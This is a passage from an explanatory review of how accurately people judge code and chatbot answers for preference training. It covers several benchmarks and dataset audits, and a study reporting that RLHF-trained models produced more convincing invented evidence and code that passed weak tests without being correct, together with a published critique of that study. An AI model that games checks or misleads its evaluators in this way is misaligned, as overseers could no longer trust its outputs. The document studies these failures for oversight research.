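Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*. They built CodePrefBench, a collection of paired programs, and had 18 software developers choose between the programs in each pair. Nearly all the developers had more than two years' experience. Three of them judged each pair, by majority vote.

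The pairs differed in one of three ways, each with its own reference judgement:

- Correctness. One program passed a large set of tests, and the other failed at least one.

- Efficiency. Both programs gave the right result, but one needed more processor instructions to do so.

- Security. A static analyser, which scans code for known dangerous patterns without running it, had found a vulnerability in one program. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a corrected version, and the researchers ran the analyser again to confirm the fix.

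Liu and colleagues report scores of 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for efficiency and 59.7% for security. These are not shares of correct choices, because developers could also call two programs equal, and each such verdict earned half a point. The published margins make it possible to separate the verdicts:

| Difference between the programs | Pairs | Right choice | Called equal | Wrong choice | Right when they chose |
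|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 352 | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| Security | 207 | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% |

The developers' security score of 59.7% reflects insensitivity to security differences rather than a preference for insecure code. They saw no difference in 153 of 207 pairs, chose the secure program in 47, and chose the insecure one in about 7. When they did make a choice, they picked the secure program nearly seven times out of eight. The score alone doesn't show this, because it could also come from developers who chose the insecure program in 40% of pairs.

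Insensitivity can still produce biased labels when the form doesn't allow ties. Suppose the developers had been forced to choose in those 153 pairs and had always picked the shorter program. If the security fix always made the program longer, the insecure version would have won 160 of the 207 pairs, or 77%. A reward model trained on these labels would score insecure code higher, even though no developer wanted insecure code.

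The developers' confidence ratings did not show which labels needed expert review. They could report low, high or very high confidence, and none of them reported low confidence in any of the three categories, so a company that sent only low-confidence labels to a security specialist would have sent none. They were very confident in 19.2% of their security labels, compared with 11.3% for efficiency, where they made a choice far more often.

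The faults were visible in the code. Several language models that only read it scored above 95% on security, and Mistral Large 2 reached 99.5%. The developers therefore probably lacked the specialised knowledge to recognise dangerous patterns.

On correctness the order was reversed, with the developers scoring 84.9% and the best model 68.9%. Running the programs may explain part of the developers' lead, since their notes mention manual testing. They may also have been helped by the way the pairs were made. In every pair, a person had written the correct program and a language model the faulty one, so a developer who could recognise human code had a clue unrelated to the fault.

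The developers made the most wrong choices when judging efficiency. They picked the slower program in about 70 of 352 pairs, even though three people voted on each pair. If their errors were independent and nobody called a pair equal, each developer would have to be wrong about 30% of the time for a majority to be wrong in 22% of its choices. A shared habit, such as assuming that the shorter program is faster, could produce the same result with fewer individual errors. Liu and colleagues publish no breakdown by length or style that would distinguish these explanations.

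Liu and colleagues have some evidence on style from language models. Their main comparisons left out comments, the plain-language notes that programmers write beside their code. When they put the comments back, one of their models fell from 63.0% to 59.1% on correctness and another from 59.5% to 53.3%. They suspect that good-looking comments make faulty code seem right. The study did not test whether comments mislead developers in the same way.

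### Two annotators who agreed with each other

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SCCGBench*, studied code that requests data, such as a weather forecast, from a web service. They took real functions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and gave language models a short description of each function's purpose. A model's program counted as a hit if it made the same type of request to the same server and path as the original function. The researchers ran the programs with a fake network library that recorded each request and returned a placeholder, so nothing reached the internet.

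Of 3,672 programs from six models, only 1.9% were hits. Most looked like competent code for contacting a service, but 69.8% called the wrong server. Another 25.5% had a syntax error or failed to put together a complete request.

Two annotators judged 100 of the generated programs blind. Their verdicts on whether a program had the right server, path and type of request matched the automatic ones almost perfectly, with kappas between 0.86 and 1.00. Wang and colleagues also asked them whether the code "can run successfully". On this broader question, they matched the automatic verdict on only 55% of programs, with a kappa of 0.05, though they agreed closely with each other.

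Random noise can't explain this combination of close agreement and low accuracy. If each annotator were right on 55% of programs and their errors were independent, both would be right on 30% and both wrong on 20%, so they would agree on only about half. Their close agreement means that they were wrong about largely the same programs. According to Wang and colleagues, the annotators relied on surface cues and overestimated what would run.

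The annotators' verdicts may have had some value despite the kappa of 0.05. Suppose that 3 of the 100 programs were hits, and that the annotators accepted all 3 along with 45 of the failures. They would agree with the automatic verdict on 55 programs, and kappa would be 0.06. Their miss rate, the share of failures they accepted, would be 46%. Wang and colleagues don't publish the mix of hits and failures in the sample, so this is only one possibility.

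In this example, the annotators judge programs one at a time and are biased toward accepting code that looks complete. In a pairwise comparison, the same habit could appear as insensitivity. If both programs looked complete and only one called the right service, the annotators would have no reason to prefer either, and their choices would look like guesses.

Part of the disagreement may come from the question annotators were asked. One description asked for the current weather at a location. The original function used a weather service on RapidAPI, a marketplace for APIs, while the model's program called OpenWeatherMap's own public service. The program fails under the benchmark's rules, but with a valid key it might well return the weather, so an annotator could reasonably say that it can run.

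A small live check supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues sent some of the requests to the real services, and those from hits succeeded in 95 of 104 attempts. But five of nine requests counted as misses also succeeded, because they reached a different path that the same server accepted. Nine requests are too few to estimate how often this happens, and most misses went to a different server. Still, the automatic verdict was stricter than the question the annotators answered, and some of their apparent errors are differences in standards.

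### Reading compared with writing a test

*CoSQA+* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately people judge code without tests. It paired questions people typed into Bing with Python functions from open-source projects, and annotators decided whether each function did what the question asked. These are correctness judgements, and programmers, not language models, wrote the functions.

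To create reference labels, three developers with three to five years' experience each wrote and ran test programs for 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, then labelled the pairs according to the results. They settled disagreements by majority and discussion. Python experts who judged the pairs without test programs matched the reference labels 89.1% of the time (±2.6 points). The language model DeepSeek-V3 matched them 88.3% of the time by reading alone, and 93.9% of the time in a system built by Gong and colleagues that also let it write and run tests for unclear cases.

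The experts also agreed with each other more when they had test programs. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement like kappa, was 0.60 without tests and 0.82 with them. Some of the gain may come from the extra time, because an expert needed about 34 minutes per pair with a test program and 8 minutes without one.

A rough estimate from the 0.60 suggests that most of the errors the experts made without tests were random. If half of the pairs were true matches, 0.60 would mean that two experts gave the same verdict about 80% of the time. If their errors were also independent, the accuracy formula from the Chatbot Arena audits would put each expert's accuracy at about 89%, almost exactly what Gong and colleagues measured.

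If matches were less common, making up only a fifth of the pairs, the same alpha would imply an accuracy of about 93%. Since the experts reached only 89.1%, they would have had to share some of their mistakes. Gong and colleagues don't report the proportion of matches or how many errors came from accepting bad functions rather than rejecting good ones. They also don't make clear whether 89.1% is the accuracy of single experts or of their combined verdict. If it is the combined verdict, noise would explain less of the error.

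Even so, these experts disagreed with each other far more than the two annotators of Wang and colleagues did, perhaps because the tasks differed. A search query such as "text removing illegal character in python" can be read in many ways, so experts can disagree about what it means. When code calls a web service, it is easy for everyone to assume that a plausible address is real.

### Votes by people who can run the code

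*BigCodeArena* describes a site where visitors can interact with what each of two programs produces, such as a web page, a game or a chart, and can edit the code and run it again. The site shows neither result until both programs have finished, so that a faster model gains no advantage. It recorded more than 14,000 conversations in five months. Some came from 15 volunteer programmers, whom the researchers recruited because public votes arrived slowly.

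The researchers argue that people need to run code to judge it reliably. They give the example of two photo gallery programs that both look reasonable as source code, but only one displays a working grid of images. For their ranking, they kept 4,731 votes, all from conversations in which the code had run. The ranking therefore has no comparison group of voters who only read the code, and in the main results nobody voted once after reading the code and again after running it. As a result, the ranking can't show how many people would change their vote after running the code, or whether the new vote would be better.

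Indirect evidence suggests that the output mattered. The researchers asked 15 language models to predict the visitors' verdicts, with a tie as a third option. They first gave the models only the conversation and the code, then added the output, such as error messages and screenshots. With the output, 13 of the 15 models predicted the verdicts better. For example, GPT-4o rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 56.7% to 62.3%. Two versions of InternVL3 got worse, one by more than ten points.

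The gains were largest for diagrams and games, where a person judges mainly what appears on the screen. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 55.0% to 71.8% on diagrams, but only from 52.0% to 57.9% on logical and algorithmic problems. Visitors probably responded to things that the models could not work out from the source code. A skilled programmer might have been able to, so these results don't show what human readers would have missed.

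Predicting the votes more accurately also does not make them more correct. A visitor who opens a page sees whether it looks good and whether the buttons respond, but not whether it stores passwords safely or fails on an unusual input. Running the code may strengthen a preference for attractive pages over sound ones. The two programmers who re-judged a sample of these votes mostly agreed with the visitors, but they also ran the code, and the same attractive pages could have impressed them.

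The site could test this directly by asking visitors to vote after reading the code, then showing them the output and letting them vote again. Separate tests would determine which program was correct. Running the code would have reduced errors if most changed votes moved towards the correct program, but it would have replaced one bias with another if they moved towards the more attractive program whether or not it was correct.

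### When the test is the weak point

One search in Gong and colleagues' collection is for how to check in Python whether a folder exists and create it if it doesn't. The function paired with it splits a path at the slashes and creates a folder for each part except the last. The automatic system tested the function with the path "test_folder/sub_folder", found that the second folder was missing, and marked the function as not matching the search.

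But the function's input is called "file_path". Given "reports/june.txt", it creates only the folder "reports", which is what a programmer about to save a file would want. Whether the function matches the search depends on what the person searching had in mind, and the test relied on an assumption about that. An annotator who accepted the function would be marked wrong against this reference, despite having a reasonable argument for accepting it.

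Gong and colleagues examined ten cases in which the automatic system disagreed with the experts' reference. In three the search was ambiguous, and in another three the experts were wrong. In two the system had misinterpreted a technical term or a description of behaviour. In the last two, the test checked whether the function worked but not whether it matched the search. Ten cases are too few to establish how common each problem is.

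Tests also have to run, and about 16% of the automatic system's test programs never did. When Gong and colleagues removed the part of the system that repaired such failures, for example by installing missing libraries, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 85.4%, below the 88.3% that the same model achieved by reading alone. A test that crashes for an unrelated reason can look like evidence against a good program, so an auditor who doesn't investigate the crash may judge less accurately than one who only reads the code.

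Other automatic references also have gaps. CodePrefBench counts a program as secure once the analyser no longer raises an alarm, but an analyser can miss a weakness it has no rule for or flag code that is harmless in context. Some of the 153 pairs that developers called equally secure may therefore have been close to equal, although the language models' high scores suggest that most contained a recognisable difference. Liu and colleagues also included only pairs with a clear-cut difference. Ordinary pairs of answers often differ less, so developers would probably call more of them equal.

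No test exists for some choices between programs. Liu and colleagues also asked their developers which of two programs they would use, without naming a criterion. Both programs came from the same language model and answered the same task, one of 309. Only 145 pairs received three labels that did not conflict.

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs in which both programs solve the task but differ in the amount of comments, division into functions, readability or computational complexity. Three experts judged each pair on a six-point scale with no neutral option. In a separate survey, 25 programmers said that how much these qualities matter depends on the requirements of the company and the project, so two experts who choose differently can both be right.

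In one published pair, two programs calculate Fibonacci numbers with the same code, but one has far more comments. One expert strongly preferred the version with more comments, and the other two preferred the version with fewer. Both versions print a warning for negative numbers, but that check doesn't catch 0, which makes them crash. The experts only had to say how much commenting they preferred, so this fault didn't affect their labels. If the question had been which program was correct, only a test that included 0 would have shown that neither was.

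## Training data rated flawless and then re-examined

Most chatbot answers aren't programs, so an auditor can't check them by running them. OpenAI instead used a language model, CriticGPT, to look for problems in answers from its own training data that contractors had already scored, then asked contractors to look again. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which is based on GPT-4. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes passages that seem wrong, and comments on each.

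### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

OpenAI first tested CriticGPT on two sets of short Python programs with known bugs. The programs came from ChatGPT's answers.

For the set of inserted bugs, contractors added a subtle fault to a program and described it as if they had found it in a code review. One contractor took a function that made a list of n separate empty lists and changed it so that all n entries were the same list, so adding an item to one added it to all of them. OpenAI asked contractors to choose bugs that a critic model missed at least once in three attempts.

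The natural bugs are mistakes that ChatGPT made by itself. In each case, a contractor had given the program a low score during ordinary labelling and pointed out a clear fault.

Neither set can show how often contractors miss errors in ordinary work. The natural set excludes any bug that every contractor overlooked, so it understates how often they miss errors. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe than the natural ones, so they probably lead to an overestimate.

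Contractors then reviewed the programs. They came from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and typically took about 50 minutes per review. Some worked alone, and others started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete.

To score the reviews, other contractors compared four reviews of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They had the description of the known bug and rated from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included) whether each review pointed it out. They also rated whether a review left out any severe problem, complained about trivia or reported a problem that didn't exist.

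McAleese and colleagues chart the catch rates without giving exact figures. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than contractors working alone. Contractors helped by CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false problems. Contractors without help reported the fewest false problems.

For natural bugs, the paper reports that judges preferred CriticGPT's review overall to a contractor's in 62.8% of comparisons, and the joint review to an unaided contractor's in 60.4%. Each figure has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the data don't show whether the joint reviews were better or worse than CriticGPT's.

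Haste can't easily explain what the contractors missed, since they spent far longer on each program than the raters in Hosking and colleagues' study spent on each pair of answers. McAleese and colleagues attribute the missed bugs mainly to the shortness of the contractors' reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Length also helps CriticGPT in a less useful way, because a review with more comments is more likely to mention the known bug but also more likely to contain false alarms.

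Catching more bugs doesn't guarantee better labels either. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a difficult programming problem without running the code. One solution had passed a set of tests and the other had failed. Comments from an early critic model did not significantly improve the contractors' choices.

### A second look at flawless answers

The researchers then ran CriticGPT on what they call a large subset of the ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". These ratings are preference labels given as quality scores for single answers. Most of the answers were not code, although CriticGPT had been trained mainly on code.

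When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues write that CriticGPT found "hundreds of errors", but they don't report how many answers they ran it on or how often it flagged a problem. If "hundreds" means between 200 and 1,000, contractors reviewed roughly 800 to 4,200 answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

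CriticGPT may have raised the rate from 6% to 24% by picking out worse answers than average, or by helping contractors notice real errors. But contractors may also have believed some of its false claims. OpenAI's research announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges that contractors sometimes label wrongly after reading about a nonexistent problem in the model's critique.

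A critique can also mix sound and doubtful comments. In one of the paper's examples, a program should open files only from a folder called "safedir". It checks only whether the file's path begins with that name, so it would also open files in a folder called "safedir2". CriticGPT's critique identified this weakness but overstated the severity of other issues in the same program. A contractor who has just confirmed the first comment may check the next less carefully.

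Contractors rejected or played down the critic's claims in 76% of cases, so they did not simply defer to it. Even so, a modest amount of misplaced trust would make the 24% confirmation rate too high as an estimate of serious errors. Suppose contractors confirmed every serious error but also accepted one in ten false or trivial claims. Then only about 16% of the reviewed answers would have a serious error, and about a third of the confirmations would be mistaken.

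OpenAI could have measured this by showing some contractors the same answers without the critiques, and by asking experts who had not read the critiques to settle the disputed claims. The paper also doesn't break down the confirmed errors by length or tone, so it can't show whether the first contractors were systematically biased or made scattered mistakes.

McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic model could introduce a consistent bias into labels, because contractors who all read comments from the same model may all make the same mistakes. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its labelling. In a later post about a newer code reviewer, it wrote that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use.

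### From errors found to an error rate

The 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Suppose contractors rated 10,000 answers flawless, the critic flags 2,000 of them, and reviewers correctly confirm serious errors in 24% of those, or 480. The total still depends on the 8,000 answers that nobody reviewed:

| Error rate among unflagged answers | Errors among unflagged answers | Errors in all 10,000 answers | Share of errors the critic found |
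|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 560 (5.6%) | 86% |
| 6% | 480 | 960 (9.6%) | 50% |
| 24% | 1,920 | 2,400 (24%) | 20% |

In the last row, the critic does no better than picking answers at random, although its confirmation rate is the same as in the other rows. To find out which row is right, the auditor must review a random sample of the unflagged answers. If 8 out of 400 contained a serious error, the best estimate would be 160 errors among the 8,000 unflagged answers and 640 in total. Allowing for sampling error, the total would be between about 560 and 800.

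OpenAI's 6% figure can't replace this check. The second contractors worked without help, so they may have missed the same errors as the first contractors. The paper also doesn't say that the second contractors reviewed only unflagged answers.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, did include a comparison group when they audited HelpSteer2, an openly released collection of answers that people scored for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They started with the 8,433 answers that had the top score. To find suspicious ones, they gave a language model one answer as an example and measured how much this changed the probability it assigned to the answer to a similar question:

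shift = log P(answer | question, with the example) − log P(answer | question alone)

A negative shift means the example made the other answer harder to predict. The researchers averaged the shifts for each example and flagged 344 answers whose averages were far below those of their neighbours. They then searched for a similar answer with a score below 2 to pair with each flagged answer, and found 70 pairs. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to assess whether both answers in a pair had the same flaw despite their opposite scores.

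Gemini confirmed flaws in 18 of the 70 flagged pairs (25.7%), including invented citations, wrong dates and ignored formatting instructions. It also confirmed flaws in 4 of 70 randomly chosen pairs whose top-rated answer was not flagged (5.7%). These rates happen to be close to OpenAI's, but here the same judge followed the same instructions for both groups, so leniency alone can't explain the difference between them.

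The comparison group also shows how much such a search can miss. Without the flagging step, the procedure would have produced 2,610 pairs, 2,540 of them unflagged. At the comparison group's rate of 5.7%, the unflagged pairs would contain about 145 more confirmed flaws, with a range of 40 to 355 because the sample was small. The search therefore probably found only about one flaw in nine, even though flagged pairs were more than four times as likely to contain one.

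A model made these judgments, and no expert checked them. Song and colleagues suggest that raters gave top scores to invented content because it was fluent and well formatted, but this part of the audit didn't test that explanation. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that HelpSteer2 had three to five annotators for each pair, so a shared habit of rewarding fluency and formatting is plausible. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) says that the developers removed samples on which annotators disagreed strongly from a later version of the collection. This removes some random errors but keeps those that all the annotators made.

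### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

MultiPref is the best-documented open dataset for comparing human experts with crowd raters. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it as 10,461 pairs of answers, each labeled by two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Both groups judged the pairs as part of the original design, and the experts did not re-examine the crowd's labels.

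*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares experts with crowdworkers. On 2,885 pairs where each group reached a verdict without a tie-breaking rule, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Their majority labels differed on 23.6%, which presumably includes pairs where one group chose a winner and the other a tie. The paper concludes that differences between annotators are not just noise in measuring the same thing.

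The 9.2% alone doesn't establish this. With two people in each group, the 2,885 pairs are presumably those on which both experts agreed and both crowdworkers agreed. Suppose that one answer is always better and that all four people independently choose wrongly 18% of the time. Two people in the same group are then both wrong on 3.2% of pairs and both right on 67.2%, so when they agree, they are wrong 4.6% of the time. The two groups would contradict each other on

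2 × 0.046 × 0.954 ≈ 0.088

or about 9% of such pairs, even though experts and crowdworkers were equally accurate and had no bias.

The experts' labels are also unreliable for individual pairs, since the two experts who judged the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. A developer who replaced one crowdworker with one expert would still have many labels that another expert would disagree with. Ties probably account for part of the disagreement, as they did in the VisionArena audit. They make up about 26% of the labels in the part of MultiPref used in *ResponseRank*.

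Some pairs may have no better answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had people verify labels in a large pool of preference data, and found pairs in which the user's question was vague and both answers asked for clarification in slightly different words. Annotators discarded pairs they couldn't decide and prioritized objective, uncontroversial ones, so the remaining pairs are not a random sample of the pool.

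### Bad answers with correct labels

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited HH-RLHF, the collection that Anthropic released with its work on helpful and harmless assistants. For part of it, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and then identified the more harmful of two. The researchers randomly sampled about 4,200 of the answers that had won these comparisons and classified them by hand:

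- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused or explained why the request was harmful.

- 44.5% were unhelpful, for example because the model repeated the question or wrote nonsense.

- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the other answer was worse.

The audit judged each winning answer by itself and did not relabel the pairs, so the 88% figure doesn't measure how often crowdworkers chose the wrong answer. They had to compare two answers, and a harmful answer can be the less harmful one. The figure is still a serious warning for developers who treat every winning answer as a good example to copy.

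In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers tried to correct HH-RLHF labels without experts. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed the 25% of labels that conflicted with its scores. A language model trained on the changed labels beat its starting version 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. The researchers infer that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. But the method could also have reversed correct labels from the few raters who did not share a common bias.

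Developers may miss faulty labels if they look only at the reward model's accuracy. When *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly reversed 10% of the HH-RLHF training labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A bias shared by the training and test labels could be even harder to detect this way.

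## Human checks before and after preference training

Training a model on people's approval may make its answers harder for people to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025) by having people judge answers from the same models before and after RLHF. The evaluators judged whether each answer was correct, rather than which answer they preferred.

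### Timed verdicts on known answers

The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose one and argued for it. Readers with no time limit had already established which answer was right. The programming task used APPS, a collection of problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

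For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each had three minutes to read the passage and the model's argument and decide which answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers originally hired 45 readers and 20 programmers but dropped those who did badly in practice rounds, including readers who simply agreed with the model.

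Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 otherwise. On a program, they earned up to $9 for a correct verdict and as little as $1 otherwise. They did not know which version of the model had written an answer, and nobody judged the same question twice. An "unsure" verdict counted as a rejection.

The starting models were Llama 2 7B, which the researchers had trained to imitate arguments from an earlier study of debate, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, which they had trained on correct programs. They then applied RLHF with three different rewards:

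- For reading questions, a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments.

- Also for reading questions, a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

- For programs, a reward for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so this reward was meant to imitate a human check.

### More approval without more right answers

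| Training reward | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | All wrong verdicts before | All wrong verdicts after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Approval is the share of all outputs that evaluators accepted. It rose in all three setups, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

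The table also shows which outputs gained the extra approval. Accepting one more wrong output raises both approval and the number of wrong verdicts. Accepting one more right output raises approval but lowers the number of wrong verdicts. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, then

extra approvals of wrong outputs = (rise in approval + rise in wrong verdicts) / 2

For programs, this gives (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14.3 points, so practically all the extra approval was for faulty programs. With the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes, wrong answers accounted for 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific reward, approval of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approval of right answers fell by 4.8.

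The rise in errors doesn't seem to come from a few gullible evaluators or from less effort. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained. Readers used their full three minutes on both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The evidence on programs is the weakest statistically, because only ten people judged them and the test across evaluators gave a p-value of 0.049.

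The miss rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Judging by how the researchers drew their sample, each setup probably had about 100 of these questions. If one person judged each output, the margin of error would be about 10 points for a single miss rate and 13 points for the difference between two. The miss rates increased by 18 to 24 points, which is more than either margin.

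Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the evaluators' explanations to find out what had changed. The trained reading model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented or selective evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model's code was harder to follow but more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

They also trained models by rewarding only right answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and the miss rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than the extra training itself, caused most of the harm.

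### Faults in the training setups

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, challenged the claim that this training was standard. They had set out to build on the original paper and found the problems while rerunning its code. They posted their critique in December 2025, and ICLR published it in its 2026 blog post track. They report different faults in each setup.

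With the task-specific reward, the reward model did not receive the passage, either when it learned from people's verdicts or when it scored the new answers, so it could learn which arguments sounded right but could not check them against the story. The model being trained did receive the passage, but the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text was still enough to settle the question, and it judged the text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions.

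A model that knew the answer to 12% of the questions and guessed on the rest would be right about 56% of the time. The starting model was already right about 52% of the time, so training could hardly have improved its accuracy. The highest achievable accuracy may be somewhat above 56%, because GPT-4o judged whether the text settled the question unambiguously, and a weaker clue can still improve a guess. Even so, the lack of improvement on reading questions is weak evidence of what RLHF does to a model that can find the answer.

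The setup based on Chatbot Arena votes used the same shortened passages. Its reward model was trained on ordinary chat votes, but it too scored the reading answers without the passage. Chandna and colleagues also found that the starting model chose answer B 88.5% of the time and the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, which Wen and colleagues had not known. A model that always argues for the same letter can raise its reward only by arguing better.

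The programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code, which people find harder to check, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programs.

They also object that the paper doesn't mention the missing or shortened passages. An appendix table lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the reading model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it. A reader therefore could not have learned of the fault from the table.

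### One setup corrected and run again

Chandna and colleagues corrected the setup based on Chatbot Arena votes. They first ran the original code and got the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Then they made three changes:

- Both the reward model and the model being trained saw the whole story.

- Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, replaced Llama 2 7B.

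- The model reasoned before giving its answer, and the reward model received new instructions on how to judge it.

Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. An appendix reports a rise from 36% to 70%, perhaps because it counts unfinished answers early in training as wrong. Either way, the model learned to answer correctly when it could see the evidence and the reward model could check it.

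A further run doesn't support the critique's claim that the missing and shortened passages caused the entire original pattern. When Chandna and colleagues took the full stories away again but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The new model or the new instructions must therefore have removed the fall in accuracy, while the full stories produced the large gain. The new instructions also describe a checker that marks whether each quotation appears in the story, which would make invented evidence less rewarding. Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of the model and the instructions, but argue that the original result is fragile either way.

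They define exploiting the reward as a rising reward together with falling accuracy. A model whose accuracy stays flat while its arguments become more persuasive would not meet this definition, yet people might still approve more of its wrong answers.

The corrected run shows that accuracy can improve under a better setup, but nobody judged its answers, so it's unknown whether the remaining wrong ones were easier or harder for people to catch. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the other two setups. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and they had a limited academic budget.

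### The reply

The online version of the critique includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They write that they used flawed rewards deliberately, to see what a model learns from flawed supervision. They say they never instructed the models to deceive people or directly rewarded them for doing so. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may well use them.

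Studying flawed rewards is reasonable, because real reward models also learn from people who overlook things. But a reader with three minutes can still search the passage for a quotation, and these reward models were not given the passage. According to Chandna and colleagues, the earlier experiments on which the study was based gave their judges other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The reply also describes a narrower study than the paper did. The paper presented its pipeline as standard, and a reader would not have expected a standard pipeline to include a reward model that can't see the text under discussion.

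Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions, such as OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update. But they doubt that the paper shows how strongly the incentive acts in standard RLHF, which trains on annotators' labels, and they think its effect sizes are probably inflated.

That criticism is convincing for the two reading setups. It is weaker for programs, because nobody has shown that the effect disappears when the faults are fixed. The programming result also has a narrower scope. The model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, and evaluators relied mostly on a few easy tests of their own, so the training targeted the same kind of check that people used. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to pass a weak check without solving the problem, but it is not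 evidence about reward models trained on preference labels.

The shortened inputs probably do not fully explain the large rise in missed errors, because the models trained on true results likely received the same shortened inputs. If they did, the reward must have contributed.

### What the miss rates still show

All the reported faults concern the training. The evaluators saw the full passages and problem descriptions, and they judged real outputs against known answers. The miss rates are therefore still a valid measure of how these people judged these outputs before and after RLHF. But the criticism undermines the inference that ordinary RLHF would cause a similar increase.

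The rates before RLHF are more useful for auditing human judgement because they don't depend on the disputed rewards. On reading questions, people accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers. If about half of the starting model's answers were right, the overall error rates imply that people also rejected roughly 35% to 45% of the right ones. Random guessing would give 50% for both, so the evaluators did only somewhat better than chance. They seem to have accepted most of the wrong answers because they had trouble telling them from right ones, not because they trusted the model.

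The time limit probably explains much of this. A passage of 5,000 tokens is around 3,800 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Three minutes is enough to skim it or search for a phrase. The rates come from hurried checks of long documents, so they shouldn't be applied to short answers or to checks without a time limit.

The starting model was also unlike a typical chatbot because it usually chose the same letter and had learned to write from people arguing a case. If it saw only shortened passages when writing, it had to invent support for many of its answers, and a reader with the full passage should have found that support fairly easy to refute. A stronger model that had read the whole passage might make fewer errors, but people might miss a larger share of them.

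The most informative baseline figure is the miss rate for programs. Evaluators accepted 29.6% of the faulty programs, even though they had experience with Python, had ten minutes, and could run the code. The miss rate in Kabir and colleagues' study was higher, but both rates come from small groups and the tasks were very different, so the difference means little.

### Whether training enlarges a bias in the labels

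Apart from Wen and colleagues' reading results, there are theoretical and experimental reasons to expect RLHF to enlarge some biases. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when it enlarges one of them, a preference for answers that agree with a user's mistake. Their mathematics applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks.

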